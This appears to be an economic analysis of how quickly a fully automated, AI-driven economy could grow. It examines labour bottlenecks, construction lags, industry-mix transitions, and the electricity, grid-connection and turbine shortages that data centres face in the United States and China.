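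This helps sort the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades. Their examples include calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. Factories could multiply even if only people did the first three. Negotiation and electrical work are closer to what an industrial buildout needs, although new factories could use wiring designed for robots to install.

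The theorem assumes that every task can be done with a finite amount of computing power, which sceptics doubt, and it gives no dates. Output in Restrepo's model grows only as fast as computing power, or at a fixed multiple of that rate if AI also does the science, so the theorem does not predict explosive growth. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so the constraint on output moves from people to hardware and energy.

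### One task in twenty

Binder accepts that cost disease is real but does not think it stops physical production from expanding. He argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. He expects that AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks by then.

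His figure is the table's entry for fixed proportions with all workers moving. At one doubling a year, output would reach 20 times its starting level after 4.3 years. A small remainder of human work would therefore have little effect on the early years of a buildout and then slow it abruptly.

The argument works only if "one task in 20" means one in 20 of the tasks people do now, measured by working time. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81% of all tasks in private business. If that share rose to 95%, the share left to workers would fall from 19% to 5%, and each remaining task would have only 3.8 times as many people as before.

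Freed workers must also be able to do the remaining tasks. A redundant accountant cannot repair a high-voltage transformer without training. If the newcomers were half as productive as the people already doing those tasks, the twentyfold expansion would shrink to 10.5-fold (out of every 100 workers, 5 experienced ones and 95 newcomers would do the work of 52.5 experienced workers, up from 5). If none of the newcomers could do the work, there would be no expansion. But wages for the remaining tasks would be extremely high, which would draw people into training, and AI could guide beginners step by step. Proportions are also never completely fixed. With σ at 0.3 and full mobility, the limit would be a 72-fold expansion rather than a twentyfold one.

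So twentyfold is a reasonable round number for a world in which people do 5% of today's human work. Binder's expectation that AI would then automate the rest is less certain. The reward for automating the last tasks would be enormous, and Restrepo's proof relies on that incentive. But a large reward does not guarantee a technical solution, and it would not directly change a law that reserves a task for people.

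### When the slow input is not labour

Most of this debate treats human labour as the scarce input. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's model stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. The post predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with energy among the remaining limits. These dates are one blogger's forecast. The argument about elasticity is only partly right, because a low elasticity would still tie output to whichever input grows slowest, even if that input is no longer labour.

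Moving workers between jobs does little to relieve a shortage of electricity, copper or a machine that only one firm knows how to make, so the twentyfold argument does not apply to these inputs.

Complementarity alone does not rule out fast growth, however. Binder's economy grows fast even with fixed proportions, the strictest case, because it can make more of every input it needs. Output growth depends on how fast the supply of the scarcest input can grow. If factories needed electricity in fixed proportion to output, and its supply could grow by only 20% a year, output growth would eventually slow to 20% a year, doubling output every 3.8 years. An input that cannot increase at all, such as land, caps output unless producers learn to use less of it per unit of output. Human labour is close to fixed, since population grows by about 1% a year at most in rich countries.

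Time is also an input, and intelligence cannot always save it. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, imagines AI as "a country of geniuses" and lists several things that limit what added intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. For example, researchers who experiment on cells and animals have to wait for them to grow. Amodei expects intelligence to eventually overcome many of these limits, but not all.

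Suppose developing a new alloy takes a year of design and a year of testing for corrosion. If AI reduced the design time to nothing, the project would still take a year. More laboratories could test a thousand alloys at once, but if each test depended on the result of the one before, ten rounds would take ten years. Delays like this slow improvements in technology more than they slow the copying of factories that firms already know how to build. Binder's rate assumes no new technology, so slow experiments would not reduce it. They could hold back Davidson and Hadshar's accelerating growth, which depends on robots becoming steadily easier to make, because engineers need time to find out how each new design wears in use.

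## Building time and the shift to capital goods

Factories take months or years to build, even when firms know exactly how to build them, and the steel, concrete and machinery committed to them produce nothing until they are finished. This construction lag lowers the growth rate for as long as growth continues. A fully automated economy would also start with too few plants that make machines and metals, because people today mostly buy consumer goods and services. Correcting this shortage would be a one-time adjustment taking several years.

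### Why waiting costs more when growth is fast

Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that at an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years for a factory adds about 10% to its cost. His capital data already include a cost of roughly this size, because investors have to finance a project during construction. The wait would matter far more in an economy growing at 0.8 a year, where resources put straight into working machines would multiply almost fivefold in two years (e^(0.8 × 2) ≈ 5).

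A simple equation shows how much the wait slows growth. Suppose each machine makes k new machines a year. If the new machines start work immediately, the number of machines, K, grows at the rate k. If they take L years to enter service, the machines that start work today are those that a smaller stock began making L years ago:

dK/dt = k × K(t − L)

In steady growth at some rate g, the stock L years ago was e^(−gL) times its present size. Dividing both sides by the present stock gives

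g = k × e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. If k is 0.8 and the lag is one year, g = 0.49 fits, because an economy growing at that rate was 61% as large a year ago, and 61% of 0.8 is 0.49. The table gives g for other lags and for more productive machines.

| Construction lag | k = 0.8 | k = 1.6 | k = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
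| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.51 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Without a lag, machines that are four times as productive make growth four times as fast. With a two-year lag, they almost double the growth rate, and with a five-year lag, they raise it by about 70%. Cutting the lag from five years to one would double the growth rate even with the original machines.

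Shorter building times matter more than better machines when the growth rate times the building lag (g × L) exceeds one, meaning the economy grows more than 2.7-fold during a single lag. This product is mostly below one for Binder's growth rates and lags, so better machines still help more in his calculations. But better machines also speed up growth, which makes building time matter more, so he treats lags in more detail when he turns to redesigned production methods.

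In an appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu model the wait differently. Some of their investments become productive quickly and others slowly, with an average wait of 1/η years. If growth without delays would be G, the actual rate g solves

g² + ηg − ηG = 0

Erdil and Besiroglu take G, the growth rate without building delays, to be about two-thirds a year when all output is reinvested. An average wait of 18 months for new capital reduces growth to 62% of G, and an average wait of three years halves it. If every wait were exactly 18 months or three years, growth would fall to 57% or 43% of G, because none of the new capital would arrive early. They think the average wait is probably a few years, so they expect a substantial slowdown, but not one that would rule out very fast growth.

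Economists call this kind of lag "time to build". Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy with such a lag has a single path of steady growth and approaches it in waves. The survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) attributes the waves to uneven past investment, which leaves an uneven stock of capital today. If investors rushed to order plants in the first year of a buildout, many would open together after the lag and produce another surge of equipment. Output in any one early year could therefore be a poor guide to the long-run growth rate.

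### How long plants take to build

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder divides new capital into structures and everything else, which he calls equipment, and gives each its own lag. The table shows the resulting growth rates at emergency utilisation, using his central cost for robots and computing and ignoring any rise in mining costs.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
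|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The longest lags in the table raise the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Equipment lags matter about as much as structure lags of the same length, because the two kinds of capital have roughly equal weight in a fast-growing economy.

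Binder's main estimate uses effective lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which he puts at about half the construction time. Builders commit materials gradually, so the first concrete is tied up for the whole project and the last machine for only a few days. If they spend evenly over a year-long project, the average dollar is tied up for six months before the project is finished.

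Spending isn't always spread evenly over construction. Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* says a large data centre takes about two years to build, with steel and concrete going in first and computer chips last. Servers account for about two-thirds of the cost, according to Binder's figures. If servers are put to use almost as soon as they are paid for, and the rest of the money is spent a year before use on average, the average lag, weighted by cost, is only about four months.

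However, a finished plant may not start work at once, and everything in it sits idle until it does. Tesla's battery plant in Shanghai, for example, was one of the fastest-built large factories on record. The Lin-gang Special Area (2024), the industrial zone where it stands, expected construction to take seven months from groundbreaking to completion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) gives nine months from groundbreaking to operation. The average material would have sat idle for 3.5 months during construction and another two afterwards, for an effective lag of 5.5 months.

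Binder's example of best practice is Tesla's car plant in the same zone. He writes that it took 168 days, and that the best large factories take about six months from groundbreaking to operation. That estimate is somewhat too short. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) reports 168 *working* days from permits to the electricity connection, or nearly eight months at five days a week. A photograph in Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021) shows the site still empty in January 2019, six months after Tesla received approval. Tesla began trial production in October 2019, but the city government dates the start of operation to January 2020, about a year after groundbreaking.

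The correction hardly weakens his main estimate. He says most factories take one to two years to build, which implies effective lags of six months to a year. His six-month figure for structures is therefore at the fast end of current practice. He suggests that robot crews could cut the effective lag to two or three months, which is shorter than Tesla achieved in Shanghai.

Other kinds of plant take much longer to build. The last three figures in this table come from You On AI's *Infrastructure Inertia*, an online glossary entry that draws on the energy researcher Vaclav Smil.

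| Project | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Tesla battery plant, Shanghai | 9 months |
| Tesla car plant, Shanghai | 1 year |
| Large data centre | 2 years |
| Chip plant | 4 years |
| Power station | 3–10 years |
| Transmission line | 7–10 years |

The glossary's figures are rough and probably include planning and approval as well as construction. They still suggest large differences between structures that a single lag would leave out.

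Long building times limit how quickly an industry can respond to better technology. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States estimates that chip output would grow by 8.4–9.1% a year over the next two or three years if humanoid robots became available tomorrow, compared with 7% without them. This is one engineer's estimate, and it covers less time than it takes to build a chip plant, so it is weak evidence about growth after new plants open. However, it makes a very fast start in chipmaking hard to believe.

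In principle, a fast-growing economy could still include plants that take a very long time to build, if builders started early enough. If the economy grows at 0.5 a year and a transmission line has an effective lag of four years, builders would have to commit resources for an economy e^(0.5 × 4) ≈ 7.4 times as large as the present one. Transmission lines that would take 1% of output without a lag would then take more than 7%.

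Planning a long transmission line would be harder than paying for it. If the project took eight years, the economy would grow about 55-fold between the first plan and the first use, and few investors would stake money on a forecast of that much growth. They would probably try to avoid long lines, for example by putting factories next to power stations.

### Permits and order queues

Binder later replaces the two lags with separate lags for each industry. The growth rates for redesigned production methods come from his fast case, which assumes that permits take no time and construction proceeds at record speed. Some steps still take a minimum time, because concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure.

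He also counts only the time needed to make an item, not the time an order waits in the supplier's backlog. By his figures, a power transformer takes three months to make, but in March 2026 a buyer had to wait 128 to 144 weeks for one, according to *Counting Atoms* (2026) by Theo Saville, who runs a company that makes software for machining.

In steady growth, it is correct to leave the wait of more than two years for a transformer out of the lag, because including it would count the same shortage twice. The queue forms because customers want more transformers than the factory can make. The factory still delivers everything it can produce, and the queue itself uses no steel or copper. More factories would solve the shortage, and Binder's equations already include the capital and building time they would need.

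A similar argument applies to permits. A firm usually applies before it buys most of its materials, so a year's wait for a permit ties up less money than a year's delay halfway through construction. If firms know what they will need, they can also apply years in advance.

Neither argument works well in the first years of a buildout, when few firms would have ordered or applied in advance. A new customer would have to join the back of the queue or pay someone ahead for their place. One missing part can also keep a whole plant idle. CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission construction, reports that some key electrical equipment takes 18 to 36 months to obtain. If a factory took nine months to build but its electrical equipment arrived after 24, everything in it would stand idle for 15 months, and the effective lag would rise from about 4.5 months to nearly 20. A sensible owner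 would start building later to save money, but the factory wouldn't open any sooner.

Governments would still require permits once AI became capable enough to drive an industrial buildout. Tesla got its approvals in Shanghai quickly enough to surprise an analyst quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek, but it had unusually strong official support there.

Binder's fast case is therefore reasonable for an automated economy that has been growing for some time under willing governments, but it is too optimistic for the first few years. An effective structure lag of one to two years seems safer for that period. With equipment lags of up to three months, his table gives growth rates of 0.47 to 0.59 per year, or doubling times of 1.2 to 1.5 years. Those rates assume the economy already has the right mix of industries, which it would not have at the start.

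### Too few machines at the start

The shift towards machinery in Binder's fastest-growing economy comes with a similar shift towards metals. Primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, rise from 0.6% to 6.7% of output, and fabricated metal products from 1.0% to 6.4%. To produce 16 times as many machine tools, a country would first have to build the machines that make them.

Binder starts with a simple model of this transition. Investors divert a fraction f of today's output, Y, into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, K, grows both from its own production at the maximum rate g and from the outside investment:

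dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing and the rest of the economy stays the same size, then

K(t) = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If that takes capital worth c years of output, the doubling happens after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/f)

Suppose g is 0.6 and c is 3. About 13% of US GDP now goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all of it went to the automated sector, total output would double in 4.5 years. If investors diverted only 0.1% of GDP, doubling would take 12.5 years. (Binder gives about five and twelve years.) Cutting investment by a factor of 130 therefore delays doubling by only eight years, because the sector's own growth soon matters far more than the money that started it. From the 13% starting point, halving g adds more than two years, compared with about one year for halving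 investment.

The first investors in the new sector would all want the same machine tools, and the existing economy makes few of them. This model leaves out that constraint, because in it outside investment supplies the sector with whatever it needs.

Binder builds a second model with 71 industries. A planner decides how much each industry should produce and how much new capacity to add, but no industry can produce more than its plants allow. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today. The planner's exact goal makes little difference because of the turnpike theorem, which says that the best way to produce large amounts of almost anything is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. Similarly, the fastest way to a distant town usually involves getting onto the motorway early.

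The industries grow at different speeds. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a low level and the planner can move resources there from elsewhere. Construction takes longer. Utilities, mainly electricity and gas, grow slowest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses utility output as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy.

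With no construction lags and maximum reinvestment, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years at today's utilisation. At emergency utilisation, the first doubling takes 2.4 years and the second takes another 1.4. The gain from running equipment for longer is large because it is available immediately, before anyone builds a new plant. However, this gain depends on full automation from the first day, because robots would have to staff all the extra hours.

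The next table adds construction lags. Equipment runs at emergency utilisation, and half of output goes to investment.

| Construction lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years more |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |
| 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years more |

A one-year lag adds more than three years to the first doubling but less than one year to the second, probably because the lags follow one another at the start. To expand electricity supply, the economy needs more generating equipment, which requires more machinery and metal, which require new plants. Binder also assumes that no projects are under way when the transition begins, so no new capacity can arrive until a full lag has passed. Later, plants at every stage are under construction at the same time.

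With a six-month lag, the first doubling takes two years longer than the second. That difference is a fair estimate of the delay caused by starting with the wrong mix of output. Growth afterwards approaches the same rate whatever the economy produced at the start. If people invested 30% of output and the lag was a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

Binder notes two simplifications that work in opposite directions. The transition could take longer because investors might hesitate before moving their money and the first automated builders would still be learning. But firms would probably have built many more robots, chip plants and power stations before full automation arrived, which would shorten the transition.

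The model's all-knowing planner also avoids mistakes that real investors would make, such as building a factory that then has to wait for a transformer. Grouping the economy into 71 industries can also hide a shortage of one specialised machine, even more easily than grouping it into 398 could. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder himself describes a messier process in which investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might employ more people for a while.

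Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how waits for computing power have already grown. AI developers used to rent small amounts of it. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of chips, which took a long time to negotiate and deliver, and further growth requires new data centres and chip plants. Small expansions can use spare capacity, but large ones have to wait for construction.

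A first doubling in four to five years looks closer to the fastest plausible outcome than to the most likely one. An economy that had already built much of the necessary industry might double sooner. Without that preparation, ordinary mistakes in timing and coordination could easily add a few years.

### Reusing existing buildings

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of which would be of little use to a fast-growing industrial economy. Binder tests whether reusing capital such as offices and shopping centres would speed up the buildout by letting the planner in his model dismantle it and use the parts in new plants. He finds that energy output would double only a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large share of the capital survived the conversion.

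Most of the existing capital stock is already producing things that people need, so the planner cannot take it without lowering living standards. Much of what would be surplus in a growth-focused economy is housing, which contains very little that a steelworks could use. Asking people to postpone purchases of long-lasting goods would also help little, since these make up less than 2% of consumption in Binder's data.

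Individual sites can be worth more than this average suggests. An old electricity connection may account for little of a site's recorded value, yet it can save years of waiting. Binder's model measures capital in dollars, so it would miss most of that benefit. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, US data-centre builders reused power infrastructure from closed factories for two decades, and Google's first data centre stood across from a former aluminium plant. But the supply of such sites is limited, and the same essay argues that the industry's suppliers will now have to expand production.

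### Would automation fix construction?

If existing buildings are of little use, the transition depends heavily on new construction, an industry with a worrying productivity record. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that output per worker in the US economy more than tripled between 1948 and 2023, but in construction it fell from the 1970s onward and ended the period about where it began.

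In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) argue that measurement error is probably not the whole explanation for the sector's poor productivity record. Some economists have suspected that the statistics are wrong, because buildings from different decades are hard to compare. Goolsbee and Syverson find that builders also get less output from their materials than they used to. States with more productive construction industries have not gained a larger share of national construction, and if anything their share has fallen.

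Low output per worker does not in itself reduce Binder's growth rates, because it hardly matters how many robots a building site needs once robots are cheap. Inefficient use of steel and concrete would still matter, but his 2017 data already include it, so his estimate would rise if builders became less wasteful.

Construction's record casts doubt on the assumption that machines can do all the work. For 75 years, technology that transformed factories did little for building sites, where the ground, the weather and the design vary from one job to the next. If construction were among the last industries to automate, the number of human builders would limit the buildout. In the mix of output that gives the fastest growth, construction has about four times its present share, so an economy twice today's size would need roughly eight times as much building and, at present productivity, eight times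 as many builders.

Automation would probably remove some causes of construction's poor record and leave others. AI could produce better designs and waste less material, and robots could work through the night. The Richmond Fed also points to weak incentives to adopt new technology and build on a large scale. A boom in nearly identical factories would strengthen those incentives, because a firm could spread the cost of a new method over thousands of sites. But automation would not directly change whatever prevents productive builders from winning more of the work. If the cause is local rules or weak competition, it could last well into an automated economy.

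The Shanghai plants show that builders can already work much faster than most do, without robots. The American pace therefore depends partly on institutions, which partly supports Binder's short lags. However, he combines American building costs with Chinese building speed, and a country would need more than capable robots to achieve both.

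## Electricity supply in the first years

Data centres, which house the servers that train and run AI models, are the closest observable example of AI creating demand that a slow-building industry must meet. They are an imperfect guide to an industrial buildout because people still do nearly all the construction work. But the first automated factories would need power from the same grids and equipment from the same manufacturers, so they would probably face the same queues.

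### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). For comparison, a site that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses 8.8 TWh.

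The IEA's projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed in eighteen months. *Energy demand from AI* put it at 945 TWh in April 2025, and the agency's figure a year later was 950 TWh. The newest figure is 1,000 TWh, from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) covered in November. At that pace, data centres' electricity use would double in just under five years. The IEA says that shortages of chips and power equipment moderate its outlook, so the projection partly reflects what suppliers can deliver, and demand could well be higher.

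The world as a whole has enough electricity for data centres. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that the IEA expects world consumption to rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. That increase of more than 1,000 TWh a year is over twice what all data centres used in 2025.

The shortages are local and arise because new sites grow so fast. The IEA has tracked 93 large AI sites whose capacity rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026, doubling about every seven months. Developers also cluster in the same places. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that the grids there can now support.

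### One gigawatt from request to operation

Suppose a developer in the United States asks for one gigawatt of power in late 2026. The IEA says a data centre can be running in two to three years, but the power supply usually takes longer.

New gas-fired plants need turbines, and *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, was taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031. Siemens Energy had 69 GW on order and Mitsubishi 35 GW, according to the energy writer Jaffe (2026). In the quarter it reported in July, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of turbines and signed agreements for 20 GW. At that rate of shipment, it would need almost ten years to clear its 116 GW backlog, so its promised delivery dates imply that it plans to roughly double output.

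The backlog is still growing. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025, and in October 2026 it expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). These totals include slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule before the customer places a firm order, so some of the demand may disappear.

Solar and wind farms need no gas turbines. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, renewable plants take one to five years to complete. But most large ones have to connect to the grid. Before agreeing to a connection, the grid operator studies whether the new plant would overload lines or disturb the voltage, and which upgrades would prevent that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles data from grid operators covering about 98% of US generation. In its latest figures,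 published in July 2026 and summarised by the American Public Power Association, the median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it. The median time from request to operation was more than five years. Data centres apply to connect through a separate process, for which public figures are much less complete.

The site also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which isolates faults. Suppliers used to deliver power transformers in 6–12 months but now take 24–48 months, and the largest can take up to five years, according to Panorama's *I data center per l’IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian magazine article on the IEA's November report. Switchgear makers' order books are also full, and CURT's figure of 18 to 36 months for some key electrical equipment is a reasonable guide to the wait.

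Finally, the grid may need a new transmission line. The IEA estimates that building one takes four to eight years in advanced economies, somewhat less than the glossary cited earlier suggests.

These waits overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. If the developer and the grid operator could start everything at once, the gigawatt would arrive when the slowest item was finished, in roughly five to eight years. If nobody started on the line until the study showed it was needed, three years for the study plus four to eight for the line would come to 7–11 years. A site beside an underused substation might need only the transformers and could open in two to four years. Enough such sites exist that the IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay only about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

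### How much of the queue is speculative

At the end of 2025, power plants and storage projects with a capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting to connect to US grids. That is more than the country's existing generating capacity, but developers will never build most of it. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn, which leaves 12% undecided. If developers complete the same share of today's queue, they will build 13% to 25% of it, or 270 to 515 GW.

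Another Berkeley Lab figure suggests a similar scale. About 536 GW in the queue has a draft or signed connection agreement. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing, so this group should yield at most about 320 GW, though some projects further back in the queue will also succeed.

Three-quarters or more of the grid-connection queue will probably not lead to a power plant. Many projects fail because they can't get land, finance, a permit or a buyer, even when the developer intends to build. Developers also sometimes apply in several places to find out where connecting would be cheapest. These applications delay viable projects. When a large project withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects behind it, because the upgrades they need have changed.

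Rule changes can reduce delays in connecting projects to the grid. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, told grid operators to study projects in groups and to demand larger deposits and better evidence that a developer controls its site. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of proposed projects in 2025, and four of the large grid operators signed agreements for record amounts of capacity. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that timelines continued to shorten in the first half of 2026, when new applications of 224 GW nearly matched withdrawals of 245 GW. Berkeley Lab thinks it is too early to judge the reforms, and market conditions may explain some of the withdrawals.

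Plans for data centres are also inflated. The IEA says developers will not build all the capacity they have proposed. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that in August 2026 the agency counted plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to US data centres, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. The three big manufacturers had about 220 GW on order worldwide. Unless most of the planned US plants are already among those orders, they will be delayed until well into the 2030s or never built.

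### Ways round the grid

A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can build a power plant on the site. This is expensive because, without a grid to fall back on, the site needs spare capacity in case a turbine fails. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. In 2025 ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, put the cost of gas turbines at about $2,500 per kilowatt, three times as much as two years earlier. ADNOC sells gas, so it has an interest in how gas compares with other sources, but if its figure is right, generating equipment for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $3.3–4.3 billion, excluding fuel.

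Developers will pay this because the data centre costs far more than the on-site plant. The IEA expects $4 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030 and about 120 GW of new capacity, an average of roughly $33 billion per gigawatt, though the total also covers grids and other energy equipment. At a 10% cost of capital, a finished one-gigawatt site that stood idle for a year would cost its owners $3.3 billion, about the price of the on-site plant.

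On-site gas plants need turbines, which are in short supply, so the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily a faster route for data centres at scale. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows 47 GW of on-site gas projects planned for US data centres, but satellite images indicate that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. The agency thinks 15–27 GW of on-site gas capacity might power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

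Individual sites can move much faster. Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, draws on gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI bought the main building in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed it in September 2026 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts (MW). xAI reached that capacity in about eighteen months, partly by renting smaller turbines that suppliers could deliver quickly, whereas getting as much power through the grid could take five years or more. Other developers have since taken the same approach, and Tom's Hardware reports that even converted jet engines are now scarce, with turbine blades in especially short supply.

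Gas turbines also react too slowly to follow the power demand of AI data centres, which can change suddenly when thousands of chips start or stop a calculation together. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* describes a block of one data centre whose demand rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Batteries can absorb such swings, and the IEA expects data centres to install around 20–25 GW of them by 2030. But batteries only store energy, so covering a longer gap soon becomes expensive. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, enough storage to run a one-gigawatt site for four hours would cost $0.8 billion, and enough for three days would cost $14 billion.

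Flexible demand is much cheaper where it works. A grid operator has to plan for the few hours each year when demand peaks, so it can often connect a new customer sooner if that customer agrees to use less at those times. A data centre that halved its demand for 50 hours a year would lose only 0.3% of its annual computing. Data centres may also have unused room in their existing connections. They have about 120 GW of capacity worldwide but used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. The IEA notes that owners often ask for larger connections than they need at first and fill the buildings gradually. Flexibility can't help where no line reaches the site or the local grid is short of power for much of the year.

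Restarting closed nuclear plants avoids most of the construction, but very few are suitable. In 2024 Constellation Energy announced that it would restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft. It estimated that restarting the reactor, which has a capacity of about 835 MW, would cost $1.6 billion, and originally aimed to finish in 2028. Together with Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, it would provide a little over 2 GW.

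New small reactors could supply far more. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* reports that conditional agreements between data-centre operators and developers of such reactors have grown from 25 GW to 45 GW. None of these reactors has been built yet, and Panorama expects none before the next decade.

### The United States and China

China shows how fast a large country can add generating capacity with human workers. Its National Energy Administration reported about 3,890 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, up 16%, or roughly 540 GW, in one year. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 GW of new large plants in the same year, the most since 2002.

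| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 53 GW | about 540 GW |
| Addition as a share of existing capacity | about 4% | 16% |
| Average time to add one gigawatt | 7 days | 16 hours |
| Time to add as much capacity as exists now, at the 2025 pace | about 25 years | about 7 years |

The comparison overstates China's advantage somewhat. China's figure includes small rooftop solar panels, which the American figure excludes, and most of the capacity China added was solar and wind, which yield much less energy per gigawatt than coal or nuclear plants. China's electricity consumption rose by about 5% in 2025, or roughly 500 TWh, which is about as much as all the world's data centres used that year.

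If China's capacity kept growing by 16% a year, it would double every 4.6 years, while consumption growing by 5% would take 14 years to double. The capacity growth rate is probably closer to what Chinese industry could manage if customers wanted the power, although a faster expansion would need more storage and transmission lines. The 4.6-year doubling time is also close to the 4.3 years that the first doubling of energy output takes under Binder's planner with six-month construction lags, which makes his result more believable for a country that builds as fast as China. US builders would first have to work several times faster than they do today.

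The difference comes mainly from China's much larger factories for solar panels and transformers, a state that plans power lines and plants together, and fewer ways for local opponents to stop a project. Technology matters little, since American firms could buy or copy most of the same equipment. With these advantages, American developers could save years without any help from AI, but a country can't acquire them quickly.

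### What automation would shorten

The growth of each wait gives some idea of how much of the American delay comes from manufacturing, queueing and policy, although no one can separate the three neatly because removing one wait often exposes another. Advanced Energy United (2026), an association of clean-energy businesses, reports that the median project spent 60 months in a connection queue in 2025, compared with 20 months in 2005. Connecting a power plant has not become three times as hard, so perhaps two-thirds of the present wait comes from crowding, rules and equipment shortages. Transformer delivery times have grown from about 9 months to about 36, which suggests that three-quarters of that wait is backlog.

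The binding constraint depends on the kind of plant. Solar and storage projects make up 74% of the US grid-connection queue and need no turbines, so faster connection agreements could bring many of them into operation years sooner. Gas plants would gain little, because their owners would still be waiting for turbines.

| Wait | Main cause | What abundant AI and robot labour could do |
|---|---|---|
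| Connection study and agreement, over 3 years | Queueing and rules | Speed up the studies considerably, but not settle who pays for upgrades |
| Large transformers, 2–4 years | Too few factories | Clear the backlog once new factories open |
| Gas turbines, about 5 years | Too few factories and cautious manufacturers | Raise output after new factories open, if makers choose to expand |
| Transmission lines, 4–8 years | Planning, permits and land | Shorten design and construction, but not approval |

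AI could help first with interconnection studies, which are largely computer modelling. Many grid operators already use automation and AI software for them. But AI would also make applications cheaper to write. If developers then filed ten speculative requests where they now file one, the queue could grow faster than operators processed it, unless each request required a substantial deposit.

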